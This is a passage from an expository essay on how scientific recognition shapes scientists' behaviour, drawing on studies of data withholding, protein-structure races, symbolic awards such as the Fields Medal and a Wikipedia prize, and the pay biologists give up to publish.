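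The experiment does not show whether people who want recognition choose to share, because the rules made them share. Participants in the open group could still delay submitting a program to hide it, and Boudreau and Lakhani note that this may have caused some of the drop in submissions. Money was also at stake, so the effect of recognition alone is unknown. Each set of rules was tested on only one group, working on one problem, so a few unusually good programmers could have caused much of the difference between groups. The results for the mixed group, which mostly fell between the other two, make this somewhat less likely.

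The experiment bears on Dasgupta's argument because it suggests that effort and early disclosure can conflict. People have less reason to work for a reward they must share with those who helped them, even if the group gets a better result.

### What scientists say they do

Surveys give a better idea of what scientists do when they have a choice. Eric Campbell of Massachusetts General Hospital and his colleagues surveyed scientists at the hundred US universities that received the most National Institutes of Health funding. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Study examines data withholding in academic genetics* (2002), 1,240 geneticists and 600 other life scientists replied. Among geneticists who had asked other academics for information, data or materials behind a published finding, 47% had been refused at least once in the previous three years.

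Geneticists refused about one in ten requests, not half. Even so, 28% of geneticists said that refusals had left them unable to confirm published research.

These requests concerned published work. The authors had already received recognition for publishing, but some withheld what others needed to check or use the result. In those cases, the priority rule had led to publication without full disclosure. The data behind a published paper can also be a partial result, because its owner may be able to get several more papers out of it.

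The geneticists' reasons for refusing included the effort of supplying the material and the wish to protect their own or their students' future publications. According to KevinMD (2011), a medical blog, they worried only a little about the commercial value of their results. Dasgupta and David would expect people who want recognition to protect their future publications. Effort could deter even a scientist with no rivals, who might not want to spend a week preparing data for a stranger. More recognition for sharing data could help in both cases, but a contract to share would not reduce the work.

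Other surveys also found both secrecy and practical obstacles.

- *Codifying Collegiality* (the article on data-sharing policy in the life sciences) cites a 2000 survey by Campbell and others in which 44% of geneticists and 32% of other life scientists reported withholding data.
- *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists* describes a 2003 survey of 1,077 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in the life sciences. Of these, 23% had asked for information, data, materials or programming and received a refusal.
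- Tenopir, Allard and colleagues (2011), in *Data Sharing by Scientists*, surveyed 1,329 scientists. Their reasons for not making data available electronically included lack of time and lack of funding.

*Prepublication disclosure of scientific results* (2018), a more recent survey by Jerry Thursby and colleagues, gives a more favourable picture. It covered 7,103 academic researchers in nine fields, and in seven of those fields most researchers disclosed results before publication. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that scientists who want recognition will generally keep quiet until they have to publish. But describing a nearly finished paper to colleagues is much less risky than sharing a step towards a discovery that nobody has made yet.

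None of these surveys measured how much recognition each partial result would have earned, so they cannot test Heesen's condition directly. They show that many scientists share voluntarily and many also withhold results, sometimes to protect future papers. We would expect both if some partial results earn their fair share of recognition and others do not.

### Genome data and the Bermuda rules

The funders of the Human Genome Project required scientists to share their data rather than relying on recognition to motivate them. More than a thousand scientists in at least 19 countries took part in this thirteen-year effort to read the human genetic sequence. Boudreau and Lakhani describe how laboratories had to accept the Bermuda Principles as a condition of funding, which meant making new sequence data public within 24 hours, long before they could publish a paper. Celera, a company racing to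 sequence the genome at the same time, relied on patents and contracts to control its results.

The two-stage example suggests why a rule might have been necessary. Producing a stretch of sequence takes a lot of work, but peers may give most of the recognition to whoever works out what it means. If so, the early stage earns too little recognition for its difficulty, and a laboratory does better by keeping its data until it has analysed them. The rule does not prove that laboratories would have withheld their data, since funders may have wanted data sooner and more reliably than voluntary sharing could provide.

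At a 2003 meeting in Fort Lauderdale, however, genome researchers agreed that releasing data before publication was good for the field but recognised that it might conflict with the incentive of "publishing the first analysis of one's own data", according to *How to Incentivize Data-Driven Collaboration Among Competing Parties* (Azar, Goldwasser and Park, 2016). They therefore agreed that scientists would release their data immediately, and that others would wait to publish until those scientists had published a first analysis.

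The Fort Lauderdale agreement supports Strevens, because scientists made a bargain to share and depended on one another to keep it. It also supports Heesen's view that scientists respond to how recognition is divided, because the bargain protected the recognition they would otherwise have risked by sharing. Azar and colleagues think it worked because genome researchers were a close-knit community where reputation mattered. In a larger field, a scientist might use other people's data and publish first without much fear of the consequences.

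Azar and colleagues propose a more formal way to protect contributors. Several laboratories put their data into a joint calculation, which gives each an answer in turn. Each answer is more accurate than the last, so each laboratory can publish an improvement and get recognition for it. The scheme sets the order and accuracy of the answers so that, where possible, every laboratory does better than it would have alone. Giving the answers in turn delays the best one, but Azar and colleagues argue that without such an arrangement the laboratories might not pool their data at all. They assume that the laboratories submit honest data, which is more plausible if other scientists can repeat the experiments.

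## Races to solve protein structures

Biologists who work out the shapes of proteins compete for much the same reward that Dasgupta describes. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and how the chain folds largely determines what the protein does. Researchers can rarely patent a protein's structure, so whoever solves it first gains mainly recognition.

In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used this field to measure how much more the winner of a race receives than the loser. In a companion paper, *Race to the Bottom* (2025), they studied how racing affects the quality of the work.

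### Why proteins make a good test

Most scientific races are hard to study. Two papers on the minimum wage may use such different methods and data that the first barely reduces the credit given to the second. Scientists who have been scooped (beaten to publication by someone working on the same problem) may also give up and leave no public record of their work.

The Protein Data Bank, a public archive founded in 1971, avoids both difficulties. It holds more than 150,000 structures, and researchers solved about nine in ten of them by growing the protein into a crystal, firing X-rays at it and working out from the resulting pattern where the atoms are. Two teams that study the same protein this way should get the same structure.

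Researchers upload a structure at about the time they submit their paper. The archive records the date but hides the structure, even from the journal's reviewers, until the paper comes out, usually two to six months later. If no paper appears, the archive releases the structure after a year. It also groups proteins by how similar their amino-acid chains are. This let Hill and Stein find teams that had solved the same protein's structure without seeing each other's results, including losers who never published. The archive also reports how well each structure fits the experimental data, a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the paper's fame.

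As with the Human Genome Project, it took rules as well as recognition to get researchers to deposit their data in the archive. In 1994, Dasgupta and David cited structural biology as an example of incomplete disclosure, because researchers deliberately delayed sharing their experimental data. The people running the archive tried persuasion, public cajoling and prize drawings. From the early 1990s most journals required authors to deposit their structures, and in 1998 leading journals agreed that each structure should be released when its paper was published.

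### What coming second costs

Hill and Stein counted a race whenever one team's structure became public after a rival had deposited the same protein or a very similar one. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

One race was between teams at Leiden University and the University of California, Irvine, over the structure of an enzyme bound to its partner protein. The Leiden team collected its X-ray data in February 2012, seven months before the Irvine team. But the Irvine team deposited its structure on 27 March 2013, a week before Leiden, and published its paper in *Science* that summer. The Leiden team's paper was under review when they learned that they had lost. It appeared in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39 citations in five years, compared with 52 for the Irvine paper.

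Luck plays a large part in races this close, so comparing winners and losers mostly shows the effect of finishing order. Winners were somewhat more likely to work at one of the world's top fifty universities (28%, compared with 22% of losers), but adjusting for this and other differences hardly changed the results. The figures for losers below are adjusted for these differences.

| | Winner | Loser |
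|---|---|---|
| Published a paper | 88% | 85% |
| Published in a top-ten journal | 32% | 26% |
| Citations in five years | 29 | 23 |
| Among the year's most-cited 10% of papers | 15% | 11% |

The loser therefore gets about 44% of the two papers' combined citations. Dasgupta never meant his remark about runners-up literally, but a split of 56 to 44 is much more even than his account suggests.

Dasgupta's own reasoning may explain why. He thought science could not reward runners-up because they might exaggerate their progress or copy the winner. In these races, the deposit date proves that the loser had finished independently. Hill and Stein also looked at teams that had collected their X-ray data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival published. Their citation gap was 28%, compared with 21% for losers who had already deposited. But these teams also had time to respond, and took about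 1.4 years longer. Many added more structures, wrote more about what the protein does, or used the winner's structure to help solve their own, so the wider gap does not measure the value of proof alone.

Losing a race may hurt scientists more in other fields. Hill and Stein think scooped papers could receive less attention in pure mathematics, because a second proof of the same theorem may add less than a second experiment, which helps to confirm the first.

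Journal editors and reviewers seem to cause most of the penalty. When both teams published in ranked journals, the loser received 16% fewer citations, but only 4% fewer after adjusting for the journal each paper appeared in. *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell* occasionally publish scooped papers, but about 90% of those papers were already under review when the rival's structure came out. The citation loss also grew with delay, from none on average for teams that followed within a month to about half for those eight months behind.

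Losing also seems to affect careers, especially early ones. Among scientists who had been publishing for seven years or less, 47% of winners published another paper in the life sciences within five years, compared with about 41% of losers. The losers' later work received 34% fewer citations than the winners'. Among more experienced scientists, the difference in citations was 16%, and almost all of them kept publishing. These effects are surprisingly large for one lost race. The estimates over ten years are smaller and too imprecise to show whether the effects last.

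Scientists expect losing a race to be more likely and more harmful than it is. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27% on average. The actual rate was about 3%, or 8% for projects like the promising one in the survey question. They also expected a scooped paper to get 59% fewer citations than the winning paper. Only 9% of the scientists invited to take part replied, and those who worried about being scooped may have been more likely to reply. But if the answers are typical, recognition may motivate scientists more strongly than the actual rewards justify, because people decide how hard to work based on what they expect to gain or lose.

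### Haste and quality

A scientist who spends longer on a structure can make it more accurate, but runs a greater risk that someone else will publish first. Important proteins attract more rivals. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein therefore predicted that scientists would rush most when working on the most important proteins.

To test this, they estimated each structure's future citations using facts that researchers knew before anyone had solved it, such as which species the protein came from and how many papers had already discussed it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of estimated citations with proteins at the 10th.

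The high-ranking proteins were over 60% more likely to be the subject of a race. Teams finished them about two and a half months sooner. The work usually took 1.8 years, from collecting the X-ray data to depositing the structure. The structures were also 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, which is roughly the difference between an average structure and one at the 25th percentile.

The difference in quality might arise because important proteins are harder to solve. Large proteins are usually harder, but allowing for size reduced the difference by only about a tenth. As a stronger check, Hill and Stein examined the structural-genomics consortia, publicly funded groups whose mission was to solve a wide variety of proteins. These groups cared less about priority and published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other researchers.

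The consortia's structures were also worse for more important proteins, but the decline was much less steep. The difference between the two groups suggests that competition lowers the quality of important structures by about 0.4 standard deviations and shortens the work by more than four months. The 0.4 estimate is safer than the 0.7 because it removes any hidden difficulty that affects both groups equally. It could be too low if the consortia were also racing a little.

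After collecting their data, the consortia deposited their structures about a year sooner than other researchers did. They worked on simpler proteins, but they also had no need to wait for a paper, whereas most other scientists deposit a structure only when they have a draft ready to submit. The hope of recognition can therefore delay disclosure as well as encourage it.

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they asked scientists to imagine a project with preliminary results. They told some that a rival was almost certainly working on something very similar, and others that there was probably no rival. Among 309 structural biologists, those told of a likely rival expected to finish in 11 months on average, compared with 17 for the others. Their score for planned checks, such as repeating key experiments, was also slightly lower, by 3.4%. A larger survey of 8,237 researchers in ten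 fields found that competition shortened planned project times in every field and generally reduced planned checks.

These answers were about imaginary projects, but they agree with the archive's records. They also complicate the claim that recognition raises effort. A scientist who finishes six months sooner may be working longer hours or doing less. The lower quality suggests that at least some of the time saved comes from doing less.

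### The cost of repairs

A rough structure may be enough to show what a protein does, but designing a drug to fit the protein usually takes more detail. Drug designers commonly need a resolution of 2.5 angstroms or better (an angstrom is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a smaller number means a sharper picture). About 35% of the structures from researchers outside the consortia fell short of that resolution.

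Hill and Stein found that later teams recovered about three quarters of the lost quality, counting the best version of each structure that anyone eventually deposited. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average.

Improving on a rushed structure takes a lot of work because a team usually has to grow new crystals and start again. Suppose a careful team needs a year to reach 2.5 angstroms, and a hurried one reaches 3 in six months. If another team then spends a year reaching 2.5, the two teams together have spent eighteen months on a result that one could have produced in twelve. Other scientists get a rough structure to use after six months, but they wait eighteen months for a good one instead of twelve.

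Hill and Stein estimate that repeated work since 1971 has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion, assuming about $120,000 per structure. Allowing for uncertainty about that figure widens the range to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. By comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion.

The lower figures are more convincing. The highest ones count all 54,816 repeated structures, but only about 20,000 of these improved on the quality of the original. Some scientists would have repeated the work anyway, with better equipment or for another purpose, and the calculation does not subtract the benefit of having a rough structure early.

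Even the lowest estimate counts against the claim that recognition is cheap. In the earlier example, the ten rival scientists bore the burden of the efforts that used up the whole prize. Here funders bear much of the burden, because they pay for the new crystals and the salaries of the people who grow them.

### Rewarding the runner-up

If scientists hurry because they fear coming second, a better reward for second place should slow them down. Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021), in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, tested this in a computer simulation. Each simulated scientist usually ran studies of a certain size. Large studies gave more reliable answers but took longer, so a rival was more likely to publish first. New scientists tended to copy the study sizes of the most successful scientists.

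When the simulation rewarded priority, the population shifted towards small, unreliable studies. Larger rewards for scooped work, which journals call scoop protection, reduced the problem. So did a higher fixed cost for starting each study, because it penalised scientists who ran many small ones. Larger rewards for negative results made studies even smaller. A small study often misses a real effect, so when negative results are well rewarded, a scientist can do well by running many weak studies.

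One journal reviewer called the main results "a bit inevitable given the assumptions of the model", according to *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*, an account of the project by one of its authors. The criticism is fair, since the simulation assumes that careful work is slow and that scientists copy success. But structural biologists seem to work under similar conditions, and people behave much the same way in the laboratory. In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, Tiokhin and Derex (2019) found that competition led players to gather less information.

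Some journals already offer scoop protection. *PLOS Biology* announced in 2018 that it would consider papers that confirm or extend a recently published study, and *eLife* has a similar policy. Since most of the citation penalty seems to come from where papers appear, editors could probably remove much of it. A smaller penalty would also give scientists less reason to publish quickly, so the best size of the penalty depends on how much others gain from having a result early.

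Structural biologists once had another solution. In the field's early days, a scientist who announced that they had crystallised a protein could usually expect others to leave them alone to solve its structure. Hill and Stein think this made sense. They argue that several teams should try to grow a crystal, because nobody can predict which will succeed, but that rivals add much less once one team has done it. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer.

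### Choosing a problem

Racing also affects which problems scientists work on and which methods they try. Strevens argued in 2003 that the priority rule spreads scientists well across different lines of research. In *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, Rubin and Schneider (2021) summarise his reasoning that scientists weigh an approach's chance of success against the recognition they could expect from it, so they do not all choose the most promising one.

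Suppose twelve equally able scientists want to solve a problem and at most one of two methods can work. In this invented example, the favourite has a 60% chance of working and the outsider 20%. If all twelve use the favourite, each has a 5% chance of being first. The first to switch to the outsider would have a 20% chance, so some will switch. They stop when nine are using the favourite and three the outsider, because everyone then has the same chance, a little under 7%. If a funder paid only for effort, nobody would have a reason to switch.

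This seems to conflict with Dasgupta and Maskin's 1987 argument that rival teams choose projects that are too similar. In a hypothetical example of how this might happen, two teams use the same method, which has a 50% chance of working, and they succeed or fail together. Each team then has a 25% chance of being first. One of them could switch to a different method that has an independent 30% chance of working.

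| | Both use the same method | One team switches |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that somebody succeeds | 50% | 65% |
| Chance that the switching team is first | 25% | 22.5% |
| Chance that the other team is first | 25% | 42.5% |

Society would benefit if the team switched, but the team does better by staying, because most of that benefit goes to its rival. The team would switch only if the new method had a better than one-in-three chance, while society would gain even if the chance were much smaller. The two arguments are therefore compatible, since the priority rule can push some scientists towards neglected methods but still too few.

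Each protein is made from instructions in a gene, so the protein records show how research concentrates on well-studied genes. Half of the proteins that researchers outside the consortia were the first to solve had already been the subject of three or more papers, while at least half of those the consortia solved first had been the subject of none. Hill and Stein found races over 8% of the other researchers' structures and 3% of the consortia's.

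Some of this apparent crowding is probably useful. Human proteins attract more races than those of other species, perhaps because they are more likely to help in medicine, and society may want several teams to work on them. The consortia had instructions to cover neglected proteins, so their choices do not show what scientists would do if they stopped caring about recognition. Still, the structures they solved made related proteins easier for others to solve, and the hope of citations had apparently not been enough to get the work done.

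### Who receives the recognition

Merton noticed in the 1960s that famous scientists tend to receive more recognition than unknown ones for similar work, even though the priority rule is supposed to apply regardless of who the discoverer is. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about those who have being given more.

Protein races offer an unusually direct test because two teams with different reputations publish nearly the same discovery. Hill and Stein rated each team's reputation by the citations they expected it to receive, based on its record and university, and then compared the two papers' shares of the citations in each race.

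| Who won the race | Winner's share | Loser's share |
|---|---|---|
| One of two teams with similar reputations | 55% | 45% |
| The better-known team | 65% | 35% |
| The lesser-known team | 46% | 54% |

A lesser-known team that beats a better-known one still gets fewer citations than the team it beat. Coming first raises its share of the citations from 35% to 46%, which leaves the better-known team with 54%. The quality of the work does not seem to explain this, because both kinds of team produced structures of similar measured quality. The well-known teams may have written better papers, but the archive has no data on that.

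Readers have little time and may use a team's reputation to decide which paper to trust. This can be sensible for each reader, but it leaves lesser-known scientists with a weaker incentive than the priority rule is supposed to give them.

Rubin and Schneider argue that something similar can happen even if nobody cares about reputation and everyone sincerely tries to follow the rule. Most recognition comes from individual scientists rather than a central authority. Each scientist credits the person they believe came first, and can only credit people they have heard of. When two people make the same discovery at about the same time, the one with more contacts is likely to reach more scientists first.

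They give the example of a well-known model of how neighbourhoods become segregated, in which pieces move around a checkerboard. Social scientists call it the Schelling model, after the economist Thomas Schelling, but James Sakoda had published a more general version in the previous issue of the same journal, based on work he had begun in his dissertation twenty years earlier. Schelling hadn't stolen the idea. He later developed much of his paper in a popular book, and the model is still named after him. Similarly, some biologists pointed out that a distinction credited to Ernst Mayr had appeared in print about thirty years before he wrote about it, but they still called it "Mayr's distinction".

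Rubin and Schneider use a mathematical model of such a community to argue that recognition can build up among people who are already well connected, while members of marginalised groups lose out even if they are equally able and nobody is prejudiced against them. This also weakens Strevens's case for the rule. He assumes that whoever succeeds first will get the recognition, and that prospect makes a neglected method worth trying. A scientist with few contacts has less reason to try one if they expect a better-connected rival to get the recognition anyway.

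## The Fields Medal and an award for Wikipedia editors

Structural biologists who win a race also improve their chances of getting jobs and grants, so their behaviour does not show whether recognition alone would make them work as hard. Two studies, one of new Wikipedia volunteers and one of winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, come closer to separating recognition from money.

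### A flower for new editors

Wikipedia relies on unpaid editors, but on the English version, roughly 60% of people who register never edit again after their first 24 hours. Gallus (2017), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, tested whether an award would lead more newcomers to keep editing.

She and a group of respected editors created an award called the Edelweiss with Star for the German-language Wikipedia. Each month for eleven months, starting in September 2012, she identified people who had just made their first change to an article and whose first and last edits were at least five days apart. After a check for vandals, advertisers and duplicate accounts, about 370 people remained each month, and she chose 150 of them at random to receive the award.

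The winners found a picture of an edelweiss on their public discussion pages, with a note that there had been more than 4,000 newcomers the previous month. The award's official page also listed their usernames. They received no money, and since most editors use pseudonyms, the award could hardly help their careers. Nobody told them the choice was random. The newcomers who missed out probably did not know the award existed, so they had no reason to feel disappointed.

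The experiment covered 4,007 editors. The table shows how many made at least one edit in each period after the award.

| Period after the award | Received the award | Did not receive it |
|---|---|---|
| First month | 42% | 35% |
| First quarter | 52% | 47% |
| Second quarter | 34% | 31% |
| Third quarter | 27% | 24% |
| Fourth quarter | 26% | 23% |
| Fifth quarter | 21% | 20% |

In the first month, about one extra editor stayed active for every fourteen awards given. Some winners wrote only to say thank you. Excluding messages about the award and edits to winners' own pages, the share of editors who stayed active was still five percentage points higher among winners. The effect lasted for a year, and the small difference in the fifth quarter could be due to chance. The award may not be the only cause, because some winners later received a higher award, and other editors may have encouraged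 those who stayed.

This is good evidence that recognition with no cash value can get people to do more unpaid work. One winner wrote that they had planned to make only occasional corrections, but were now working on their first article. However, the award came as a surprise, whereas the researchers in Dasgupta's argument work hard because they hope for recognition. New editors often have their work criticised or deleted, so the award may also have reassured them that they were welcome. Established scientists are less likely to need that reassurance.

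Gallus is cautious about her result. She calculates that someone who had thought such an effect only 5% likely should now think it about 51% likely. Earlier experiments with "barnstars", informal badges that Wikipedia editors give one another, had mixed results. The most productive 1% of editors responded well, but the next 9% became no more productive, and more of them left.

### After the Fields Medal

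Every four years, the International Congress of Mathematicians awards the Fields Medal to two to four mathematicians aged 40 or under. It comes with only 15,000 Canadian dollars. Its founder, John Charles Fields, wrote in 1932 that he wanted it to encourage the winners to achieve more and to be "a stimulus to renewed effort on the part of others".

In *Prizes and Productivity*, Borjas and Doran (2013) examined what Fields medallists did after winning by comparing 47 of them with 43 contenders, who had won other major mathematics prizes and whose early work was widely cited. The two groups were similar partly because luck affects who wins. The number of medals has often depended on how much money was in the fund, and the age limit excludes some people by a few days. According to his obituary in the *New York Times*, Oded Schramm would almost certainly have won in 2002 if he had been born three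 weeks and a day later.

Before the medal, both medallists and contenders published three or four papers a year. Afterwards, the medallists' output fell by about 24% relative to the contenders'. The medallists also received fewer citations per paper and took on slightly fewer doctoral students.

The medallists also changed subject more often. Before the medal, about 5% of each group's papers were in fields far from their usual work. Afterwards the share rose to 10% for the contenders and 25% for the medallists. A paper in an unfamiliar field took about a fifth of a year longer to produce. Borjas and Doran estimate that the medal led a typical winner to write 0.6 more of these papers a year, which would take about 12% of the winner's time. That accounts for half the fall in output.

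The other half may be leisure, or it may be time spent on invitations and speeches, or on harder problems in the winner's own field. Winners who publish less may still be working just as much. Stephen Smale won the medal for his work in topology, the study of shapes that can stretch and bend, and then turned to oscillators such as pendulums and springs. A young physicist thought this new work was absurdly elementary, but it helped lay the mathematical foundations of chaos theory.

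Gross and Bergstrom's model suggests why a medal might have this effect. Scientists who need results to prove that they are working choose safe projects, and a medallist no longer needs that proof. The prize could therefore undo some of the caution that the hope of recognition encourages. However, the risks winners took did not usually lead to high citation counts. In any given year after the medal, winners became about 16 percentage points less likely than contenders to rank in the top 0.5% of mathematicians for citations per paper. The citation data come mainly from mathematics journals, so they may miss some of the winners' influence in biology or economics.

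### Hoping for a medal

The medal could still increase effort overall if many people work harder in the hope of winning it. Suppose there is one new medallist a year on average, and each publishes one paper a year fewer for the next 25 years. In a typical year, 25 past winners then publish 25 fewer papers between them. If 200 younger mathematicians hope for the medal and normally write three papers a year each, they would need to write only about 4% more to make up the loss. (These numbers are invented, apart from the rough number of medals.)

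Borjas and Doran did not measure the effect of this hope, but the contenders' later output gives some evidence. If they had been working harder to win the medal, their output should have fallen once they were too old for it. After allowing for age, it hardly changed. They may have been hoping for other prizes, such as the Wolf Prize, or they may have liked mathematics. Some of them were in the study because they won such prizes later in life, which biases the sample towards people who kept up their output. However, leaving out everyone who had won the two main late-career prizes gave similar results.

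Other prizes do not all have the same effect on their winners.

- ScienceAlert's *Winning the Nobel Prize May Bestow an Unfortunate Side Effect* describes a comparison of Nobel laureates in medicine with winners of the less famous Lasker Award. The laureates were ahead on three measures of their research before the prize, and level or behind afterwards.
- *Scientific elite revisited* (2020) found no significant fall in laureates' output in any of the three disciplines it covered. It did find that they changed topic more than chance would predict, as the Fields medallists did.
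- Economists who won the John Bates Clark Medal became more productive than similar economists who did not, according to a study that Gallus, Campbell and Gneezy (2025) summarise in *Awards*, their review of research on the subject. Borjas and Doran suspect that the medal's judges can spot promising work in progress, which would make the winners look better later on.

Winners may also differ from other scientists in ways that citations do not measure. Tian et al. (2025), in *The distinctive innovation patterns and network embeddedness of scientific prizewinners*, found that over their whole careers, prizewinners combined ideas in new ways more often than equally influential scientists who had not won. Some of the apparent effect of a prize may therefore be due to the kind of person who wins one. This is less of a worry for the Fields Medal, because winners and contenders changed fields at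 the same low rate before the medal was awarded.

### Everyone else in the field

A prize can attract other scientists to the winner's subject. In *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, a study of over 11,000 topics, Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) compared topics associated with a prize to similar topics without one. The prizewinning topics produced 40% more papers and attracted 37% more newcomers. Judges may choose topics that are about to grow, so the prizes may not have caused all of this growth.

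However, researchers working on subjects close to the winner's can lose out. *Status Spillovers* studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's appointments of biomedical researchers to prestigious funded positions. After an appointment, other people's papers on closely related subjects received substantially fewer citations, and other scientists tended to leave the area to the winner. The effect was weaker or reversed in some cases, depending on scientists' social connections and how new and prestigious the area was. The appointments also bring research money, so rivals may have avoided the area because of the winner's funding as well as the winner's fame.

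Studies outside science also disagree about how people react when someone else wins.

For *Employee Recognition and Performance* (2013), Bradler, Dur and colleagues hired more than 300 people for three hours of data entry and publicly thanked some of them after two hours. Most of the improvement came from workers who had not been thanked, perhaps because they wanted to keep up with their colleagues. But Gallus and colleagues describe a study of the review website Yelp in which reviewers who deserved an "Elite" badge and did not get one put in less effort. They also describe a company where nominees who lost an employee award became less willing to collaborate with the winner. Losing a prize one had a real chance of winning may be more discouraging than seeing a stranger receive unexpected thanks.

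### Ordinary scientists

Most scientists differ from both the Wikipedia editors and the Fields medallists. The editors were volunteers deciding whether to come back at all, while a salaried scientist decides how hard to work. The medallists and contenders were among the best mathematicians in the world. Someone with no realistic chance of a Fields Medal may work for citations and promotion instead, and neither study measured the effect of those. A more direct test of how much scientists value recognition is how much pay they will give up to publish.

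An experiment with 11,192 NASA employees comes closer to an ordinary research workplace. It tested whether the prospect of recognition would get them to use a new internal platform for sharing ideas. The Innovation Growth Lab, which collects the results of such trials, reports that recognition from managers worked but recognition from peers had no significant effect overall, though it motivated employees who were otherwise less visible. This fits poorly with Dasgupta's argument, which depends on peer esteem, but the reason may be that a NASA engineer's career depends more on managers than an academic's does.

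### When recognition becomes common

If every theorem carried somebody's name, mathematicians might care less about having one named after them. Gallus argues that awards are valuable only if they are rare, and that organisations should use them sparingly.

How cheaply a funder can motivate scientists with recognition depends on how quickly the value of each award falls as more are given out. Suppose a hundred scientists compete for one medal worth 1,000 to the winner, so each can expect 10 on average. If the funder gives out ten medals and each is still worth 1,000, the average rises to 100, and the funder gets much more effort for the cost of nine more medals. If the value of each medal falls to 100, the average stays at 10 and the extra medals bring no extra effort.

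The data-entry experiment varied how many people in each group of eight were thanked. According to the Innovation Growth Lab, performance rose by 5.2% when all eight were thanked, 7.3% when three were and 5.6% when only one was. Thanking fewer people therefore seems to have helped a little, up to a point. Repetition may matter more than rarity, but the experiment didn't test this because each worker was thanked at most once. In one of the Yelp studies, reviewers contributed more after their first badge, but less as they received further ones.

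The Wikipedia award was also less rare than it looked. The note to winners mentioned more than 4,000 newcomers, which made it seem that fewer than one in twenty-five had won. In fact, about two in five of the roughly 370 who passed the checks had won. The award still worked, perhaps because the winners did not know this, whereas scientists usually know roughly how many of their colleagues have a given prize.

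The number of science prizes has grown quickly without making the most famous ones worthless. In an earlier article, *Proliferation Of Scientific Prizes Reinforces Nobel's Distinguished Honor*, the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman counted some 3,000 science prizes in North America, five times as many as twenty years before. As her title suggests, she thought the new prizes strengthened the Nobel's position. That would protect the Nobel's value, but not necessarily the value of the other prizes.

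New prizes can become prestigious too, but they tend to pay more than older ones. Agarwal, Angeli and Gaule (2026), in *The "Missing Nobels"*, ranked the 99 most prestigious international science prizes and found that half were first given after 1980. Since 2000, the number of such prizes has grown by about 40%, while the money they pay out each year has doubled. Because these totals use each prize's present value, those added since 2000 must pay, on average, roughly two and a half times as much a year as the older ones. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this is because new prizes have to compete with established ones for the public's attention, though rich founders may simply be more generous.

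The 99 prizes together pay about $64 million a year, which is very little compared with what governments spend on research. The Fields Medal ranks fifth in prestige despite its small cash award, largely because of the mathematicians who have won it. A new prize has no past winners to lend it prestige, but the Abel Prize for mathematics, which Norway first awarded in 2003, reached seventh place with about $750,000 a year.

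## Job offers to biologists: what researchers give up in pay to publish

If researchers accept recognition in place of money, an employer that lets them publish should be able to pay them less than one that does not. Comparing salaries in the two kinds of job can be a misleading test of this, because more capable scientists may get both higher pay and more freedom to publish.

Suppose two biologists each have two job offers, one from a company that lets its scientists publish and one from a company that does not. (The numbers are invented.)

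| | Offer with publishing | Offer without publishing | Which job they take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abler biologist | $90,000 | $108,000 | With publishing |
| Other biologist | $60,000 | $72,000 | Without publishing |

Each biologist would earn a sixth less in the job that allows publishing. The abler biologist accepts the lower pay because she expects to make more discoveries, so the chance to publish them is worth more to her. The other biologist chooses the higher pay. The abler biologist therefore earns $90,000 in a job with publishing, and the other earns $72,000 in a job without it. Comparing only these two salaries would wrongly suggest that publishing jobs pay 25% more.

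### Several offers to the same person

The economist Scott Stern avoided this problem by comparing offers made to the same scientist. For *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), he surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral job (a temporary research post after the doctorate) at leading universities and medical centres. For each offer, he asked about the salary, whether the employer allowed publishing, how strongly it encouraged publishing, and whether the biologist could continue their current research.

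Stern's main sample was small, with 164 offers to 66 people, according to *Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Williams, 2015). The more scientific jobs paid less when he compared offers made to the same person. When he compared all the offers regardless of recipient, those jobs paid slightly more, though the difference could have been due to chance.

Williams puts the discount at about 20%. Stern's estimate was −0.19 on a logarithmic scale, meaning the more scientific jobs paid about 17% less than the others, or the others paid about 21% more. Stein also says in her teaching slides, *Incentives in Science* (2024), that postdoctoral researchers accept a 20% pay cut for more academic freedom. That figure also comes from Stern, so it is not separate confirmation.

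The discount may understate what publishing is worth to scientists. A company can benefit from letting its scientists publish, for example by hearing sooner about discoveries elsewhere, and scientists may be able to bargain for part of the gain. In Stern's model, the difference in pay between a scientific job and another job is

γ(φβ − α)

where γ is the scientist's ability, α is the value of scientific freedom to a scientist with an ability of one, β is the company's extra profit from that scientist's freedom, and φ is the share of the extra profit that goes to the scientist. If γ is one, freedom is worth $25,000 to the scientist and the scientist's share of the extra profit is $7,000, the scientific job pays $18,000 less. The scientist would have accepted a cut of up to $25,000.

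University jobs differ from company jobs in many ways besides publishing, such as teaching and job security. Stern therefore repeated the analysis without the university offers and got similar results. He also considered whether the pay gap arose because some employers made half-hearted offers to people they did not expect to hire. Accepted offers were similar to rejected ones, which suggests that it did not.

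The design does not control for every difference between employers. One company might know more than another about a candidate's ability, or offer better equipment. The sample also covers only one field and one career stage.

A more serious difficulty for Dasgupta's argument is that employers who allowed publishing also tended to offer more freedom in other ways. A biologist might take less money for the chance to follow up an interesting result, and care much less about who hears of it. Stern found that jobs offering a choice of projects or better research colleagues paid less. His study is good evidence that these biologists accepted lower pay for scientific freedom, but it does not show how much of the difference in pay was for recognition.

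### Researchers who would give up publishing for nothing

An average discount also hides large differences between people. For *A taste for science?* (2010), Michael Roach and Henry Sauermann asked doctoral students what they wanted from a job. They report that students who preferred to work in industry had a weaker taste for science than those who preferred universities, and cared more about salary and access to resources.

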